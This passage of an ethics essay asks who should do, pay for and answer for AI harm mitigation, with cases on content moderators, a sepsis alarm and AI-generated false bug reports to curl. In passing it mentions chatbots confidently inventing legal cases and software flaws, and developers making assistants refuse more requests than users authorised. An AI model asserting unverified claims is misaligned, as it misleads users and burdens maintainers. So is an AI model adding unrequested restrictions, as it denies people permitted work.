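Another objection is that some users set out to cause harm. Maitra and colleagues don't excuse these users, but reply that user misconduct is no reason for companies to relax their safeguards. That seems right, since a developer that can foresee abuse has one more reason to prevent it.

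### The case for giving users and deployers the work

The opposing argument starts from the decision to use the system:

1. People who freely choose a use, knowing its risks, should carry the work that it creates.
2. Users and deployers choose the use, and they know its setting better than the developer does.
3. Some users also intend the harm.
4. So users and deployers should carry much of the work.

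Altman expressed part of this view at a US Senate hearing in 2025, saying that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". Trusting adults in this way shows them some respect. A novelist may want a character to make a convincing threat, and a developer that insisted on checking the purpose would have to read a lot of private writing. The view also suits a large hospital system that compares several vendors and sets its own alarm threshold.

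On Scanlon's account, the first premise doesn't apply to people who lacked a real choice. A clinic that received an AI tool with its records software had few alternatives, a patient with a worrying symptom can't judge the risk, and the nurse who answers the alarms usually had no part in choosing them. Defenders of the argument can limit it to organisations and professionals that had real options, such as the hospital system or a lawyer. The argument is then much more convincing, but it covers far fewer people and excludes anyone harmed without using the system.

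The premise about intent is true but doesn't support the conclusion. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague deserves blame and should pay for the damage, but nobody would trust him to search for the copies.

### The case for letting communities decide

A third view concerns who should have the final say:

1. People should have a say in the rules that govern their shared life.
2. Mitigation involves making such rules, for example about what counts as an insult or whether a forum accepts AI-written posts.
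3. People can make good use of this say only if they have time, money and information.
4. So communities should decide how to mitigate harm, and the parties that create the need for this work or profit from the system should supply the means.

Miller's plan for climate change has a similar structure. Countries would agree on a limit for each nation's emissions, and each nation would then decide how to meet it, perhaps through a tax on industry or a carbon budget for each person. This respects self-government, and Miller also expects people to comply more willingly when they have chosen the method and think the burdens are fair. Willingness matters in volunteer moderation because nobody can order volunteers to keep working.

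Young's discussion of factories supports the premise about means. Some researchers have found that employer-sponsored monitoring schemes often fail, or even harm workers, when the workers have no meaningful part in them. But workers who can't safely organise also need outsiders to publicise their complaints, pressure employers and give material aid. Similarly, an app's moderators may know what is wrong with a filter but have no way to make its developer listen.

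A community can also choose badly. The members of a forum devoted to fake nudes would vote to keep them, and the women pictured would have no say. One possible answer is to follow Miller's scheme, in which nations choose how to meet their target but not whether to have one. A forum could decide how its members report and discuss images, while the law still required it to remove non-consensual ones.

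The objection that "community control" can be a polite name for unpaid work is harder to answer. A developer could give a forum a settings page, call the result self-government, and leave volunteers to correct every error. Even generous support can create dependence, since moderators may hesitate to criticise the company that provides their software. A fund that several companies pay into, with no say over individual grants, would reduce that pressure, but someone would still have to make the companies pay.

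### Separating doing, paying and answering

Much of this dispute comes from treating the work, its cost and the blame for failure as a single burden. A developer controls the system and profits from it, which is good reason for it to pay for the work and be accountable for failures, but doesn't enable its engineers to recognise an insult in Amharic. Moderators with local knowledge are well placed to make that judgement, but their knowledge is no reason for them to bear the cost.

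| Problem | Who does the work | Who pays | Who answers if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter misses insults in Amharic | Moderators who speak Amharic | The developer and the platform | The developer for the filter, the platform for staffing |
| A sepsis alarm fails patients over 80 | The vendor tests it, and the hospital confirms the result locally | Mainly the vendor | The vendor for the model, the hospital for how it uses the alarm |
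| A lawyer's chatbot invents a case | The lawyer checks it | The lawyer | The lawyer to the court, the developer for any misleading design |
| A generator makes a fake nude | The platform removes it and searches for copies | The person who requested it and the generator's developer | Both of them to the victim, and the platform for slow removal |

People who favour developer responsibility and people who stress local knowledge could both accept most of the table. They would still disagree about how large the payments should be and who should make the decisions. Making the decisions is separate from doing the work, paying for it and answering for it. For example, a platform can pay Amharic-speaking moderators well and still overrule them about what counts as an insult.

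The arrangement also depends on payments that seldom happen now. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from a public database of AI harms. The party responsible made a statement in 51% of cases, but only 15% involved any remedy and 6% mentioned compensation. The database relies mostly on news reports, so it misses private settlements. The researchers used a language model to classify the responses, with 87% accuracy on a test sample.

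Having moderators do the work while developers pay for it could make matters worse if payment is voluntary. A developer could accept the argument that moderators are best placed to act, hand them the work, and never pay them. Payment therefore has to come first or be enforceable, for example through a contract that sets moderators' pay and a court that will hear their claims against the developer.

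### Trauma and unpaid volunteers

Some burdens stay with workers even when they are compensated. A developer can pay for a moderator's therapy and lost wages, but the moderator still has the flashbacks. Sama paid its labellers a bonus for explicit material, and some still said the job had scarred them. Workers injured this way are owed compensation, but being prepared to pay it doesn't make the exposure fair. The employer first has to show that a person needs to see the material at all, and then has to limit the exposure and let workers stop without losing their income.

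Sharing the exposure among more people might help, depending on how distress builds up. If the tenth hour of violent video does more damage than the first, ten people watching for one hour each will suffer less in total than one person watching for ten. If every hour does the same damage, sharing spreads the damage more evenly without reducing it, which may still be fairer. The survey of African moderators can't show which pattern holds for an individual.

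Some volunteers don't want a wage, which raises a different problem. They may moderate a history forum because they love the subject, and may not want a manager or a quota. Paying them would change the activity they chose, but they can refuse a wage without agreeing to unlimited work. Someone who volunteered in 2019 to settle arguments about medieval taxation made that choice under different conditions, in Scanlon's terms, and did not agree to detect thousands of machine-written answers.

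A company can support volunteer moderators without employing them. It can build the tools they ask for, pay staff to clear the worst queues, or put money into a fund that the forum controls. These measures don't return the time volunteers have already spent on spam, so volunteers also need to be able to take breaks without guilt. A site that earns money from a forum should have people ready to cover for them.

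### Responsibility and power over speech

If developers had to pay for every harm, they would have good reason to control how people use their models. A company that is liable for what people write with its model may read more conversations and refuse more requests, including those from people with lawful but unpopular opinions. The monitoring that Lange recommends would add to this control. An insurer has a similar incentive to inspect a policyholder's house, but reading conversations is more intrusive because people confide in AI models more than in their insurers.

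Lange also sets limits on well-meant interference. Suppose a developer decides that people would be better off if its assistant resisted their requests more often, announces the change with reasons, and expects to lose money. Lange argues that the developer has still wronged people who had set up the assistant a particular way, because they never authorised the developer to impose its own idea of what is good for them. It would be like a trustee who invests competently but according to personal ideology. Changes that the law requires, or that prevent abuse or protect children and third parties, are acceptable if safety is the real reason and the developer discloses them.

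A developer can be responsible for the quality of its safeguards without being responsible for every sentence people produce. For example, it could be held responsible for letting its image generator create nude images of real people, while forums decide how rude a political argument may be. Independent reviewers could check whether a restriction that a company calls a safety measure prevents harm.

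Some conflict remains because nobody can prevent private misuse without some way of detecting it. The case for detection is strongest where the harm is severe and the forbidden request is easy to define, as with sexual images of children. It is weak for insults or political persuasion, where the developer would be judging opinions. There, it may be fairer to help the people harmed and accept that the developer will miss some abuse.

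### What each party owes curl

The reports sent to curl are a good test of these principles, because false reports and accurate ones exhausted the same few maintainers.

| Principle | Who should bear the burden of a false report | Who should bear the burden of an accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | The sender, and the AI company if its model invented the flaw | Whoever wrote the faulty code, possibly a volunteer |
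| Benefit | A sender hoping for a reward, and the AI company that sold the tool | Firms that build curl into their products |
| Capacity | The AI company and the reporting platform | Large firms and AI companies |
| Least cost | The sender, who can test the claim first | Maintainers for the final decision, the sender for a working test |
| Choice | The sender | Nobody clearly, since maintainers took on the job before the surge |

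On false reports, the principles mostly agree that the sender owes the maintainers a serious attempt to reproduce the flaw before reporting it. In 2025, one report in twenty was accurate. If the senders of twenty reports each spent an hour testing their claim and dropped it if it failed, they would spend 20 hours and spare the maintainers 19 false reports, which at two to eight hours per review would take between 38 and 152 hours. A beginner misled by a confident chatbot is less to blame than someone who keeps sending invented attacks, but both should stop if they can't test their claims.

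The AI company shares responsibility for the beginner's mistake. It can train its model to test a suspected flaw before calling it confirmed, and to say when it hasn't done so. When the company sends its own findings, no beginner shares the responsibility, and the company has the resources to check them. By that standard, Anthropic's November email left too much of the sorting to curl.

The reporting platform, HackerOne, can limit new accounts and look for repeat offenders across many projects, which a single project can't do, and it owes its users that protection. If the limits are too strict, they will shut out a newcomer who has found something serious, so the platform should also offer a way to get a working demonstration reviewed.

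When reports are accurate, the principles assign the work to different people. The principle of contribution would assign it to those who wrote the faulty code, but it would be perverse to burden volunteers for flaws in something they gave away. AI companies didn't create the flaws, but their tools have made fixing them more urgent, which is a reason for these companies to send a tested fix with each finding and to help pay for the review.

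If the work should fall to those who benefit from it, then it should fall to the firms that rely on curl. These firms can object that they accepted a gift on the terms offered. The best reply is that they owe their own customers a safe product. A carmaker that installs curl and leaves all the upkeep of curl's security to strangers is letting them do part of the carmaker's job. This argument doesn't apply to a student who uses curl at home.

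Each firm might add that its own contribution would make no difference to the maintainers' hours. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, considers a similar excuse. Six children are drowning, and three swimmers could each save two easily or three at most. One swimmer saves three while the others do nothing. Each idle swimmer can truthfully say that if they had helped and the other had not, the first would still have needed to save three. Finley replies that both still contribute to the extra burden, just as each vote for a winning candidate contributes to the victory even if no single vote decides it. They wrong both the children they leave to drown and the swimmer who has to do more than a fair share.

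Finley is writing about duties to rescue, so the argument applies to firms only if they already have a duty, such as the one they owe their customers. If they do, a firm can't excuse itself on the grounds that its own contribution would make no noticeable difference. A thousand firms paying $1,000 a year each would raise $1 million, enough for five developers at $200,000 each, even though no single payment would noticeably shorten anyone's working week. Firms could also lend staff to review reports.

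Finley thinks that people who do their part must also do some of what others leave undone, within the limits of what they can reasonably bear, but doesn't say how much. After months of overload, curl's maintainers were entitled to their break in July. The exception for customers with support contracts is harder to judge. Those customers had helped to pay for the work, so they had a stronger claim under the benefit principle. But a serious flaw reported by anyone else would have had to wait, and people who had never heard of curl would have remained at risk. Firms could have prevented that conflict by paying for substitute reviewers.

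Even with that money, curl's maintainers would have to decide which reports are right, because they know the code best. They should be accountable for handling reports honestly. A firm that ships an outdated version of curl after the maintainers have published a fix should be accountable to its own customers.
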